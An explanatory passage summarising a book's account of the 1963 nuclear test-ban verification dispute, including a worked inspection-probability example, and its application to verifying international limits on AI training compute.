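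In early 1963, the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would need some on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, not a scientific calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

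A hypothetical case shows why seismology could not settle the argument. Suppose seismic instruments cannot identify 50 events a year in one country, and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three events at random have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and those who visit seven have a 55% chance. In practice they would choose the most suspicious events and do better. A government that thinks a 28% risk of exposure will deter cheating can accept three visits, while one that wants cheaters to be caught more often than not needs seven. The number of visits was not the only disagreement, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

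Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real doubt. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity weakens the shock that reaches distant instruments, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity and hide the work. Critics of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be very hard.

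Daley expects the same dispute over a limit on training compute. Governments would have to agree how large a secret training run the verifiers must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Anyone who wanted to block the agreement could describe each new way of cheating as proof that verification had failed.

Daley proposes testing the doubts before positions harden, by agreeing on assumptions about how a state might cheat, having the results independently repeated, and publishing ranges of uncertainty. One precedent is the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing the monitoring methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI negotiators would need much shorter cycles, because improvements in training keep changing what a given amount of compute can produce. They should also agree on the standard of proof before anyone tests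 a real model, because once a test flags a country's model, its government will want a stricter standard and its rivals a looser one.
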